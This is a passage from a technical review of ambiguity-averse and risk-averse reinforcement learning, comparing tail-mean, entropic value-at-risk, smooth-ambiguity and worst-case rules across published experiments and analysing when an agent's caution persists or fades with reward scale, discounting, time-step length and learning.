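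The constrained agent exceeded the minimum in all six environments, so it had a better tail mean than every comparison agent. It also had a higher average return than the worst-case agent and the agent that maximised only the tail mean.

The objectives alone cannot explain a result this good. If an agent maximised the tail mean, no other agent could have a higher one, so part of the constrained agent's advantage must come from more successful training. One plausible reason is that only the worst tenth of runs affects the gradient of the tail mean, which makes that gradient noisy, while every run contributes to the average. Including the average in the objective may help an agent learn to handle bad cases too.

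The policies consisted of "options", reusable skills that each have their own stopping rule. The hopper learned one option for walking on slippery ground and another for jumping onto the block. The cheetah learned one for running and one for steadying its body. It used the steadying option mainly when its mass and friction had unusual values, and could still run normally the rest of the time.

These agents were not averse to ambiguity in particular, because the worst tenth of runs includes runs that went badly by chance under an ordinary model. In the simplified Ellsberg bet, where red pays 100 and black pays nothing, the worst tenth of draws pays 0 from both the known and the unknown urn, so an agent scored on those draws would be indifferent between the urns.

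### Decisions from limited data

Lobo and colleagues tested mean plus tail mean on problems where the model set comes from data. In a pest-control task, a farmer chooses among five actions of increasing pesticide strength. The 51 states are possible pest counts, and the reward is crop profit minus pesticide cost. They recorded 300 transitions from a single run, fitted a population model and drew 100 models from the posterior. They weighted the mean and the tail mean equally, and counted the worst 30% of models as the tail.

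Lobo and colleagues compared three policies: the exact solution from their integer program, a policy designed for the percentile criterion, and a policy optimal in the averaged model. The averaged-model policy had the highest mean return but a substantial probability of losing more than $5,000. The percentile policy reduced this risk but had a lower mean return and still left a long tail of bad outcomes. When they varied the weight λ on the tail mean, both their exact method and their faster approximation achieved better combinations of mean and tail mean than two percentile methods did. The percentile methods have no λ, so they imitated its effect by shrinking those methods' model sets.

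This test's main weakness is that Lobo and colleagues scored the policies on the same posterior they used to compute them. On the sampled models, no deterministic policy can beat the exact solution at its own objective. The fitted model also assumed exponential growth, but the simulated pests followed logistic growth, which slows as the population rises. The posterior may therefore have excluded the true growth model, and the comparison doesn't measure how the policies would perform against the real pests.

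Lobo and colleagues' other experiment used a simulator of tumour growth. Four numbers describe the tumour, and each month the agent decides whether to give chemotherapy. Here they did use separate test models, training five agents per method on 100 sampled models and testing them on 50 others. They took the tail mean over the worst tenth.

On the training models, raising λ improved the tail mean and lowering it improved the mean, as intended. This did not hold consistently on the test models. Lobo and colleagues attribute the difference to generalisation error, which they left for later work. The worst tenth contains only ten training models and five test models. An agent can raise its training score by adapting to the ten training models on which it does worst, but these may not resemble the models on which it does badly later.

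With a suitable λ, Lobo and colleagues' method beat both an averaging agent and a worst-case agent on the mean and on the tail mean. They say they expected this because each comparison agent ignores one of the two measures. That explains the averaging agent's worse tail but not its lower mean. One possible reason for the lower mean is that the agent planned in a single averaged model, which can misjudge a policy's true mean. Another possible reason is that Lobo and colleagues' method learned by fitting a weighted sum of features, while both comparison agents used soft actor-critic. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the learning algorithm. A designer would also have to choose λ without seeing the test results.

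### Eight methods with redrawn models

In 2022, Hau and colleagues compared a wider range of rules on three small problems from earlier research. Uncertainty about the model is small in the river problem but strongly affects the return, while the population problem has large uncertainty that makes little difference. The inventory problem combines features of both. The score is the entropic value-at-risk with q = 0.01, and higher is better.

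| Method | River | Population | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic value-at-risk, aversion falling over time | 50 | −7,020 | 294 |
| Entropic value, same aversion at every step | 50 | −8,291 | 290 |
| Entropic value across models only | 45 | −8,628 | 290 |
| Averaging | 7 | −7,259 | 287 |
| Percentile across models (RSVF) | 45 | −8,874 | 257 |
| Percentile across models (BCR) | 34 | −8,731 | 281 |
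| Tail mean across models | 34 | −8,714 | 280 |
| Tail mean of returns in the averaged model | 23 | −7,238 | 290 |

Hau and colleagues' method, in the top row, has the best score, or ties for it, in every case. This was almost certain in advance, because it is the only method designed to maximise that score. They also report that it did better than the others when they measured risk by the percentile or the tail mean, which is stronger evidence in its favour.

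Averaging did very badly in the river problem but came close to the best score in the population problem. The methods that were cautious only about the model showed the opposite pattern. No fixed amount of caution suited both problems, because the size of an uncertainty does not determine how much it affects the return.

The second row shows that keeping the aversion constant over time can lower the score. Apart from a rescaling of θ, this method is the KL-penalised objective around the averaged model. It tied for first place in the river problem, but in the population problem it scored about 1,270 less than the method whose aversion falls with the discount factor.

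The results from Hau and colleagues don't count against ambiguity aversion in problems where the model stays fixed. They redrew the model at every step, so errors in one direction tended to cancel errors in the other over a run. Their tests never included a bad model that persisted, which is what an ambiguity-averse agent prepares for.

### Bayesian agents that keep learning

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis tested smooth ambiguity in 2019 on agents that updated their beliefs as they acted. In a gridworld, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. Each ordinary step carried a penalty of 0.1, and a fall carried a penalty of 10 and ended the episode. To keep the agent uncertain, they added a second, almost identical world with the goal in another place. They averaged the results over about 100 runs.

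The averse and neutral agents behaved almost identically, differing only slightly in how often they fell. Agents that favoured uncertainty explored too much and lost more reward. The averse and neutral agents were similar partly because their uncertainty shrank as they observed more transitions. The rewards also left little room for additional caution. The penalty for a fall is a hundred times that for a step, so even a neutral agent will take one extra step to avoid a fall with a probability just over 1%. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis also measured performance against the best risk-neutral policy, so the averse agent could gain nothing on this measure by accepting a lower average reward to have fewer bad outcomes.

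The results of their second task are harder to explain. An investor can take a reward now or wait, at a cost of 0.1 per step. At each step the reward doubles with probability p and halves otherwise, before discounting. The true p is 0.45, 0.65 or 0.85, and after 20 steps the investor has to take the current reward. An agent with a mild aversion of θ = 0.001 and an agent trained on the tail mean were both overly cautious. Agents with θ = 0.01 and θ = 0.1 should have been more cautious than the θ = 0.001 agent, but they behaved much like an ordinary agent.

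If caution means taking the reward early, the objective can't produce this ordering. Taking the reward immediately gives a known amount, whose entropic value is the same at every θ. The entropic value of waiting can only fall as θ rises. An agent that prefers the immediate reward at θ = 0.001 should therefore still prefer it at θ = 0.1.

The training procedure is a more likely cause. The algorithm weights each sampled model by the exponential of −θ times its return. If two models' returns differ by 50, then at θ = 0.001 the worse one gets only 5% more weight, so the agent should learn almost the same policy as a neutral one. At θ = 0.1 the worse model gets 148 times as much weight, and a few samples can dominate each update. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis also trained the ordinary reference agent for millions of episodes and the others for only hundreds of thousands. Their plots show how returns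 vary between episodes, but not how much an agent's policy would change if they repeated its training.

The task may also have been a poor test of ambiguity aversion. After discounting, the expected reward grows at every step under all three values of p, by about 12%, 40% and 69%. When one policy is best under every value of p, averaging, smooth ambiguity and the worst-case rule can all choose it, so there is no reason to expect a change in θ to alter the agent's behaviour.

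A designer therefore can't assume that a larger θ in the code will produce a more cautious agent. Repeating the training at each setting would show whether the settings differ by more than the noise. Solving a small version of the problem exactly would also show what each setting should do.

### Learning an attitude from experience

All the agents so far follow a rule that a designer wrote. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead trained agents to form their own response to unfamiliar situations. Their method uses an ensemble, a group of neural networks that learn the same task separately. Networks with different random starting weights tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on new ones, so their disagreement can be used to detect new cases.

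They tested the method on choices between two urns, each holding ten marbles. A green marble pays 1, a red one costs 1 and a white one pays nothing. The training had three stages:

1. They trained 20 networks on urns that contained only red, white and green marbles. Each network learned to estimate the value of choosing either urn.
2. They froze these networks and added another, the top policy, which makes the actual choice. For each urn, it received the mean and the spread of the 20 estimates instead of the list of marbles. This made it harder for the top policy to respond to particular colours.
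3. They trained the top policy on urns that could also contain blue marbles, which the 20 networks had never seen. In one version blue marbles had a negative reward, and in another a positive one.

The test used yellow marbles, which were new to the 20 networks and to the top policy. One urn held only white marbles and was certain to give no reward. The other held one of 66 possible mixtures of red, green and yellow marbles. The networks received the marbles as an ordered list, and the order could slightly affect their estimates. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore presented each mixture in 100 orders to each of five trained agents, for a total of 33,000 choices.

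The spread of the ensemble's 20 estimates grew steadily with the number of yellow marbles, while the mean still rose with the number of green ones. The ensemble could therefore detect unfamiliar marbles and still account for the familiar ones. Agents that had lost reward on blue marbles came to avoid urns with yellow marbles, while agents that had gained reward from blue marbles sought those urns out.

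In a further experiment, the agent walked around a room with 20 marbles and could see two tiles in each direction. The marbles were green or red while the ensemble trained. Grau-Moya and colleagues added blue marbles, either rewarded or penalised, when they trained the top policy. They then introduced grey marbles and counted how many the agent picked up in 80 steps, over 200 random layouts. Agents rewarded for picking up blue marbles again sought novelty, and those penalised for it avoided novelty. But here the top policy received the ensemble's raw estimates, not just their mean and spread. Raw estimates can reveal what the agent is looking at, so this is weaker evidence that the top policy responded to disagreement alone.

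Disagreement among the networks also has a limit as a signal: it detects unfamiliar inputs but can miss familiar ones whose consequences have changed. If an input is always zero in training, as the one for "yellow" is, its connection weights stay at their random starting values, so the networks respond differently when a yellow marble appears. But if the reward for green marbles changed from +1 to −1, all 20 networks would agree on the wrong value.

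It is debatable whether the trained attitude is ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's sense. The top policy maximises its expected reward, and disagreement did predict losses or gains in its training. An agent could make similar choices by expecting yellow marbles to give the same reward that blue ones had given. With an urn of four green, two red and four yellow marbles, the agent refuses if it expects −1 from each yellow marble, because the expected reward is (4 − 2 − 4)/10 = −0.2, and accepts if it expects +1 from each, because the expected reward is then +0.6.

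Offering both sides of the same bet would distinguish these explanations. Suppose an urn holds only yellow marbles, and the agent can accept or refuse a bet on their unknown payoff and a second bet on the negative of that payoff. An agent that expects a payoff of −1 from yellow marbles would refuse the first bet and take the second. An agent that avoids disagreement itself would refuse both, much as Ellsberg's respondents did. The urn tests did not include this pair of bets.

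Grau-Moya and colleagues used a different method, much closer to a stated rule, to train attitudes towards known randomness. Their simulator drew several possible next states and selected one with probability proportional to exp(β × the agent's own estimate of that state's value). A negative β makes bad outcomes more common during training. A KL-penalised adversary with θ = −β reweights outcomes in the same way, but the KL-penalised objective also adds the penalty back to the agent's value. An urn with five red and five green marbles is worth −0.76 to an agent trained with Grau-Moya and colleagues' method at β = −1, compared with −0.43 under the KL-penalised objective.

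The formula predicts that at β = −1, an agent should prefer a mixture of red, white and green marbles to a guaranteed 0 only if the green marbles outnumber the red by more than 7.4 to 1. This is true of 12 of the 66 possible mixtures, whereas a neutral agent would accept 30. The trained agents chose the urn with the guaranteed 0 most of the time at β = −1 and took more risks as β increased. At β = 0 they were close to neutral but not exactly neutral. Grau-Moya and colleagues suspect that the cause is noisy training or the tendency of reinforcement learning to overestimate values.

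The agents behaved similarly when they had to learn what the urns contained over 20 draws. Those with β at or below 0 began with the urn whose marbles were all the same colour, since a single draw reveals its reward. Their choices settled after about eight draws.

A designer can't use a formula to predict what an agent trained with the ensemble method will choose. To make the agent more cautious, the designer has to change its training cases, for example by increasing the penalty for blue marbles, and then test how it responds to something new.

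## When the caution lasts and when it fades

A designer who relies on an agent's caution needs to check that it persists. One test is whether the agent declines to act when a single plausible model predicts disaster. In the running example, acting returns −50 under one model and +10 under all the others, while doing nothing returns 0. The test gets harder to pass as the disaster-predicting model's weight shrinks, which tends to happen as the agent collects uneventful data.

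### The disaster-model test

The table shows the value of acting when the bad model has a weight of 0.1 and after new data have cut that weight to 0.001. The agent declines to act if the value is negative. "Exponential rule" means smooth ambiguity with exponential φ.

| Rule | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| Mean plus tail mean, q = 0.1, λ = 0.5 | −23.0 | 9.7 |
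| Exponential rule, θ = 0.02 | −0.4 | 9.9 |
| Exponential rule, θ = 0.15 | −34.7 | −4.7 |
| α-maxmin, α = 0.5 | −20.0 | −20.0 |
| Worst case | −50.0 | −50.0 |

An averaging agent acts at both weights. The mean-plus-tail agent declines at 0.1 but acts at 0.001. Under Lobo and colleagues' limit, the adversary can multiply a weight by at most 5.5 at these settings, which raises 0.001 to only 0.0055, far below the 1/6 at which the agent would be indifferent. The agent therefore starts acting once the weight falls below about 0.03. To keep it from acting at 0.001, the designer would have to raise λ to 1 and cut q below 0.006, so that only the worst 0.6% of the models counted.

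The worst-case agent and this α-maxmin agent ignore the weights, so they would still decline if the weight were one in a billion. That is why they pass the test, and it is also the main criticism of them.

Under the exponential rule the answer depends on θ. If the bad model has weight w and predicts a loss of L, and the other models predict a gain of g, the agent declines when

w × exp(θL) + (1 − w) × exp(−θg) > 1

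because the logarithm in the entropic value is then positive and the value negative. At w = 0.001 this requires θ above about 0.132. A simpler condition comes from dropping the second term, which is always positive. The agent is certain to decline if the first term alone reaches 1, which happens when

θ ≥ log(1/w) / L

For w = 0.001 and L = 50, this gives 0.138, close to the exact figure. At w = 0.1, it gives 0.046, well above the exact 0.0185, because the second term is still large when θ is small.

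The required θ grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, so each tenfold drop in the weight adds about 0.046 to it. The gain g no longer appears in the formula, so at θ = 0.15 the agent would refuse to act even if the models with the other 99.9% of the weight predicted a return of a million. The mean-plus-tail rule avoids this extreme only by making the caution somewhat less durable.

### The scale of the rewards

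In the formula, θ appears only multiplied by a loss, so the units of the rewards matter as much as θ does. If every reward in the running example is divided by 10, acting returns +1 or −5. With the bad model's weight at 0.1 and θ still at 0.02, the value of acting changes from −0.43 to +0.37, and the agent acts. The agent would need θ = 0.2 to behave as it did before.

Rescaling the rewards doesn't change the underlying problem, and an averaging agent would choose the same policy at either scale. Engineers often rescale rewards to keep neural network training stable. If they don't adjust θ too, they can remove the agent's caution without noticing.

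Decision theorists distinguish between choices that stay the same when the same amount is added to every return and choices that stay the same when every return is multiplied by the same factor. An exponential agent has only the first kind of constancy. Fabbri and colleagues note that maxmin preferences have both kinds, while variational preferences, which include those with a KL penalty, are guaranteed only the first. The tail mean has both. An exponential agent becomes more averse to ambiguity when every return is scaled up, but people don't reliably do this. Fabbri and colleagues report that almost half the subjects in Baillon and Placido's experiments fitted the opposite pattern.

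### Distance in time

Discounting also shrinks rewards, so it weakens the exponential rule in the same way. The aversion that applies t steps ahead is θγ^t, which falls from 0.02 to about 0.0024 after 20 steps when θ = 0.02 and γ = 0.9.

If the agent must choose now between acting and doing nothing, it values acting at −0.43. If the choice is 20 steps away, it values acting at +3.6, measured in the rewards of that later step. Even one step of delay changes its choice, since 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 is just below the threshold of 0.0185.

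So the agent plans to do later what it refuses to do now. Under the method of Hau and colleagues, it follows this plan because its policy depends on the time as well as the state. If the designer instead restarts the planner at every step, with θ reset to 0.02, the agent declines to act at every step while still planning to act later.

The aversion fades more slowly in patient agents. With γ = 0.99, θ takes about 210 steps to fall to 0.0024. Applying the same θ at every step, as the KL-penalised Bellman equation does, prevents the fading. Otherwise the problem is worst where harm is slow to appear, as when a drug's side effects take years to develop. Discounting already reduces the weight of such harm, and the falling aversion reduces it further.

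### Short time steps

Under the recursive smooth rule, which applies φ at every step, a robot that chooses an action 100 times a second is less cautious than one that chooses ten times a second, even though both face the same world.

The total deduction for ambiguity shrinks as the steps get shorter, because the variance between models over a step of length ε is proportional to ε². Aversion to known randomness doesn't fade, because the variance of random fluctuations is proportional to ε. For example, a quantity might grow at an uncertain average rate and also fluctuate at random, with each source contributing a variance of 1 over one unit of time. Dividing that unit into 100 steps leaves the total deduction for the fluctuations at about θ/2 but cuts the total for ambiguity to about θ/200.

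*Smooth Ambiguity Aversion toward Small Risks and Continuous-Time Recursive Utility* (Skiadas, 2013) proves that as the time steps shrink, the smooth rule's valuation approaches that of an expected-utility agent, which has an attitude to risk but is neutral to ambiguity. The proof covers a broad class of continuous-time problems, in which the randomness comes from continuous jitter, sudden jumps or both. The paper reaches the same conclusion for a related rule that penalizes changes to the probabilities, when there is only jitter.

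The caution also fades when the agent learns. Hansen and Miao analyze an agent that starts with a normally distributed belief about the growth rate and updates it after each observation. A surprising observation then changes the agent's forecast for the whole remaining period, so more is at stake in each step. But the deduction for ambiguity is still proportional to ε² per step, and its total vanishes as ε goes to zero.

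Their explanation is that the adversary incurs the same KL penalty for changing the weights on the models however short the step is, but the change does almost no damage over a very short step. The penalty per unit of damage therefore grows without limit as the step shrinks, and the adversary stops changing the weights.

The small stakes of each step only partly explain this. In a one-shot setting, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino (2011), in *Does Uncertainty Vanish in the Small?*, find that aversion to risk and aversion to model uncertainty both have at most a second-order effect on small bets, so a bet a tenth the size carries about a hundredth of the deduction. The two effects then shrink at the same rate, and the effect of model uncertainty shrinks faster only if the uncertainty itself disappears in the limit. Short time steps resemble this exception, because the disagreement between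 models becomes negligible relative to the noise.

The usual fix is to make the aversion depend on the step length. Archankul and Thijssen (2025), in *Singular Control in Inventory Management with Smooth Ambiguity*, credit this idea to Gindrat and Lefoll. Hansen and Sargent (2011), in *Robustness and ambiguity in continuous time*, connected it with the statistics of distinguishing between models. In Hansen and Miao's version, the designer divides the aversion θ by the step length ε. With ten steps per unit of time, the aversion is ten times as large, so each step's deduction is 10θ/2 × 1/100 = θ/20, and the total is again θ/2.

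Hansen and Miao argue that this doesn't require infinite aversion as the steps shrink to zero, although it seems to. They compare θ to a discount factor, which is almost 1 for a very short interval. That doesn't mean the agent has become infinitely patient, because the rate of discounting per unit of time hasn't changed. In the limit, their agent applies the exponential rule to the rates of change that the models predict. They concede that no conversion of the parameter between step lengths is perfect.

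*Continuous-time smooth ambiguity preferences* (Suzuki, 2018) instead swaps the roles of φ and the weights. A designer can also avoid the problem by applying φ once, to the return of the whole run, because that return hardly depends on how finely the designer divides time. However, the Bellman equation then no longer holds.

### Learning

An agent that averages within each model and is cautious only between models stops being cautious once its weights settle on one model. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis point out that its best policy is then the same as a neutral agent's. In Archankul and Thijssen's model, a belief that starts with variance s has variance s/(1 + st) after time t. If s is 1, the variance falls to a tenth after nine units of time, and the deduction for ambiguity falls roughly in proportion.

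How long the caution lasts depends on the rule. Suppose the bad model starts with a weight of 0.1, and each observation is twice as likely under the good models as under the bad one. An exponential agent starts to act after one such observation with θ = 0.02, after five with θ = 0.1, and after twelve with θ = 0.2. The mean-plus-tail agent in the table starts to act after two. Making the exponential agent wait for one more observation requires raising θ by about 0.014.

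A cautious agent should behave this way if the evidence is good, since an agent that still refused after a thousand clean trials would be wasting its data. But the agent relies on weights it has computed, and these can favor one model too strongly. Suppose ten observations are copies of one, perhaps because they all come from the same afternoon, and the agent treats them as independent. It divides the odds of the bad model by 1,024 when it should have divided them by 2. With θ = 0.1, it values acting at +9.6, while the correct weight of about 0.053 on the bad model would give −21. Raising θ to 0.2 would make the agent decline in this case despite the error, but with a hundred copies it would act even at that setting.

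With a KL penalty around a single reference model, by contrast, no amount of data reduces the caution while θ stays fixed. *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, 2003) defends this for agents that fear only small errors. Such an agent worries about alternatives so close to the reference model that ruling them out would take a very long record. Because the agent discounts the future, waiting for that record isn't worthwhile, so it treats the possible error as permanent. The defence fails where the alternatives are easy to tell apart, as they are in the running example.

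### A model left out of the set

Grau-Moya and colleagues describe learning as turning ambiguity into risk. As data accumulate, an agent's rival beliefs converge on the best model in its class, so choosing the worst of them no longer makes a difference. If the true model isn't in that class, the agent can become fully confident in the best available model even though it is wrong.

No rule over a model set protects against this. Without the −50 model, every remaining model in the running example predicts +10, so averaging, the tail mean, smooth ambiguity and the worst-case rule all give acting a value of +10, and raising θ does not change it.

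Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making under model misspecification*, treat this as a third layer of uncertainty, beyond the randomness within a model and the choice between models. One of their criteria, which comes from recent work by Cerreia-Vioglio and coauthors, lets the adversary leave the set at a price. It values an action at

minimum over all distributions p of [ expected utility under p + (1/η) × smallest KL divergence of p from any model in the set ]

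A larger η means more fear that every model is wrong. As η approaches 0, the adversary must stay inside the set, and the criterion becomes the worst-case rule. Ghirri and colleagues apply such criteria to climate policy, using simplified versions of the models behind published emissions scenarios. Decision-makers who fear that all the models are wrong choose stricter limits on total emissions and rely less on exceeding a limit and reversing the damage later.

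The criterion protects against wrong probabilities only for outcomes to which at least one model gives a nonzero probability. If every model in the set gives a loss of 50 a chance of 0.001, the criterion allows for the true chance being much higher, and at η = 0.15 acting is worth −4.7, as in the table. But like any KL penalty, it has no effect if every model gives the loss zero probability, and acting is then worth +10 again.

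Ghirri and colleagues also note that a model's weight normally represents the probability that the model is true, which makes little sense if all the models may be false. They suggest reading it as the probability that the model is the best approximation to the truth.

Designers sometimes consider a cruder fix, which is to add a catch-all model with a small weight in which unfamiliar actions end badly. With a weight of 0.001 and a loss of 50, the threshold formula implies that the catch-all has little effect on an exponential agent with θ = 0.02, but that an agent with θ = 0.15 would avoid every unfamiliar action. The second agent would therefore never collect the data that could lower the catch-all's weight.

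### Caution that prevents learning

*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) illustrates how avoiding a risk prevents an agent from gathering evidence about it. In its example, a traveller can cross a patch of grass that may hide a snake, or walk around it. The traveller can learn each cost from a single experience, but can learn how often there is a snake only by crossing repeatedly. If the detour costs 5, a bite 100 and a safe crossing nothing, crossing is worthwhile when the chance of a snake is below 5%. A traveller who puts the chance at 6% and considers only the next crossing takes the detour every time, and never discovers that the true chance is 1%.

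That traveller is not averse to ambiguity. Aversion makes the trap larger, by an amount that depends on whether the agent accounts for the value of information.

Suppose the agent in the running example can choose on every step whether to act. The true model is fixed, one try reveals it, and γ is 0.9. If the good models are right, acting on every step returns 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If the bad one is right, the agent loses 50 once and stops. An averaging agent values the plan "try once and continue if it goes well" at 85. An exponential agent with θ = 0.02 values it at 46.6, so it makes the attempt, although it would refuse a single isolated play. A planner that treats its current weights as permanent evaluates each play in isolation, at −0.43, and never starts. Its refusal comes from short-sighted planning, which the designer could correct without lowering θ.

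An agent with θ above log(10)/50, or 0.046, refuses the first try even if it plans ahead, because the threshold doesn't depend on how much the agent could earn afterwards. Raising γ to 0.999 would increase the return under the good models from 100 to 10,000 without changing the decision.

A smaller test does help. Suppose a pilot version of the action loses only 5 under the bad model and earns 1 under the good ones, and is just as informative. The threshold then rises tenfold to 0.46. An agent with θ = 0.1 values the full-scale attempt at −27, but it values the pilot followed by full-scale action at +18. A designer who wants a very cautious agent to keep learning should therefore look for experiments that risk little before reducing the caution.

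Economists study the same conflict with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (2021) considers a choice between a safe option and an ambiguous one. An ordinary agent picks the ambiguous option if its expected payoff plus the value of the information it would provide exceeds the safe payoff. For an ambiguity-averse agent, the sum must exceed the safe payoff by an additional amount, which grows with the aversion but doesn't depend on the agent's current belief. Suppose the safe option pays 5, the ambiguous one is expected to pay 5.5, the information is worth 0.3 and the additional amount is 1. The ambiguity-averse agent stays with the safe option because the sum is 5.8 and it would have to exceed 6.

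Favorable evidence about the ambiguous option raises its expected payoff but never reduces the penalty for ambiguity. The exponential rule's penalty, by contrast, shrinks as the weights converge.

Planning to gather information is hard in general, but an exception is bandits with independent options, where trying one option reveals nothing about the others. An agent can compute a number called the Gittins index for each option separately. The index includes the value of learning about that option, and choosing the option with the best index at every step is optimal. *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (2019) extends this result to agents that are averse to uncertainty and still learn as they go. Most sequential problems don't have independent options, since an action that changes the state also changes which other actions are available.

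Eriksson and Dimitrakakis expect averse agents to explore only when convinced there is much more to gain. They suggest letting the aversion change over time in problems where the uncertainty will resolve later.

Caution can mean acting sooner. In Archankul and Thijssen's inventory problem, a manager watches a stock level drift and pays to adjust it when it gets too high or too low. The manager learns about the drift just by watching, and a manager who is more averse to ambiguity intervenes earlier. The disaster-model test assumes that doing nothing is safe, so a designer has to reverse it where waiting is the dangerous choice.

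### Setting θ

One way to choose θ is to use the threshold formula. The designer picks a loss L and the smallest weight w at which the agent should still refuse to risk it, then computes θ = log(1/w)/L. Refusing a loss of 50 at a weight of one in a thousand requires θ = 0.138. This puts θ on the right scale, because the designer states the loss in the same units as the rewards. But doubling the loss squares the threshold weight, so the same θ also makes the agent refuse a loss of 100 at a weight of one in a million, and a loss of 500 at one in 10³⁰. The choice is reasonable only if the designer has some idea of the largest loss that any model in the set can predict.

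For some beliefs, θ also has an upper limit. If the models' predicted losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20, the average of exp(θ × loss) is infinite once θ reaches 0.05, and the value of acting is minus infinity. Hansen and Miao connect such limits with the breakdown points of robust control theory.

Economists have a method that ties θ to the amount of data. The designer computes the probabilities that a KL-penalised adversary would choose at a given θ, then works out how easily a statistician could tell them from the reference model using the available data. The detection-error probability is the chance that a likelihood-ratio test picks the wrong model, averaged over the case in which the reference model is true and the case in which the adversary's is. At 50% the two models are indistinguishable, so the data give no reason to dismiss the adversary's. Near zero,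 the agent is guarding against a model that the data have already ruled out.

In the running example with known odds, an adversary at θ = 0.02 raises the chance of the bad outcome from 0.1 to 0.27. With a record of 20 independent outcomes, the test picks the wrong probability about 15% of the time. With 100 outcomes, the error rate is about 1%, and a designer would have to reduce θ to keep it at 15%. The method therefore ties the agent's caution to the amount of data observed, which a KL penalty with a fixed θ does not do.

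When the adversary shifts the mean of normally distributed shocks by d standard deviations, the error over T observations is

N(−d√T / 2)

where N is the standard normal distribution function. In more complicated models the exact error can be hard to compute, and Anderson and colleagues derive an upper bound. For a constant shift it is half of exp(−d²T/8). With 235 observations and a shift of 0.215, the exact error is 5% and the bound is 13%.

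QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture on asset prices, shows why comparing values of θ directly can mislead. To explain the high returns on US shares, the economist Thomas Tallarini needed a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50 when he modelled consumption as a random walk, and about 75 when he modelled it as fluctuating around a steady trend. Both coefficients seem absurdly high if they measure only dislike of known gambles. Barillas and colleagues reinterpreted them as measures of doubt about the consumption model, with corresponding θ values of about 0.25 and 0.37.

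Although the second figure seems to indicate the stronger fear, with 235 quarters of data the detection error is about 3% for the random walk and 28% for the steady trend, so the larger θ represents a doubt that is far harder to dismiss. A shock to a random walk is permanent, so an adversary with a given θ can gain more by distorting it. QuantEcon therefore recommends holding the detection error fixed and letting θ vary when moving from one model to another.

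The designer still has to choose an acceptable error. The method also has less information to use when the adversary changes the weights on fixed models, because the true model is drawn only once. From a long record, the designer can learn which model is true but not how often bad models occur.

Entropic value-at-risk, which Hau and colleagues recommend, replaces θ with a fraction q that doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. In the running example, with q = 0.1 and the bad model's weight at 0.001, applying it to the returns under different models gives a θ of about 0.11 and a value of −15.9 for acting. Dividing all the rewards by 10 raises that θ to 1.1, so the agent still declines. Entropic value-at-risk also removes the effect of delay when all the rewards at stake come at the same later step. If the return includes nearer rewards as well, the same θ applies to all of them, and the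 aversion still fades for the later ones.

An agent that used the tail mean with the same q would act, but one that uses entropic value-at-risk acts only once the bad model's weight falls below about seven in 100 million. Even at q = 0.5, it declines until the weight falls to about one in a thousand. A designer who carries over a familiar value such as 0.05 from the tail mean would get an agent that almost never accepts a chance of disaster. Unlike a detection error, q doesn't show whether the data have already ruled that disaster out.
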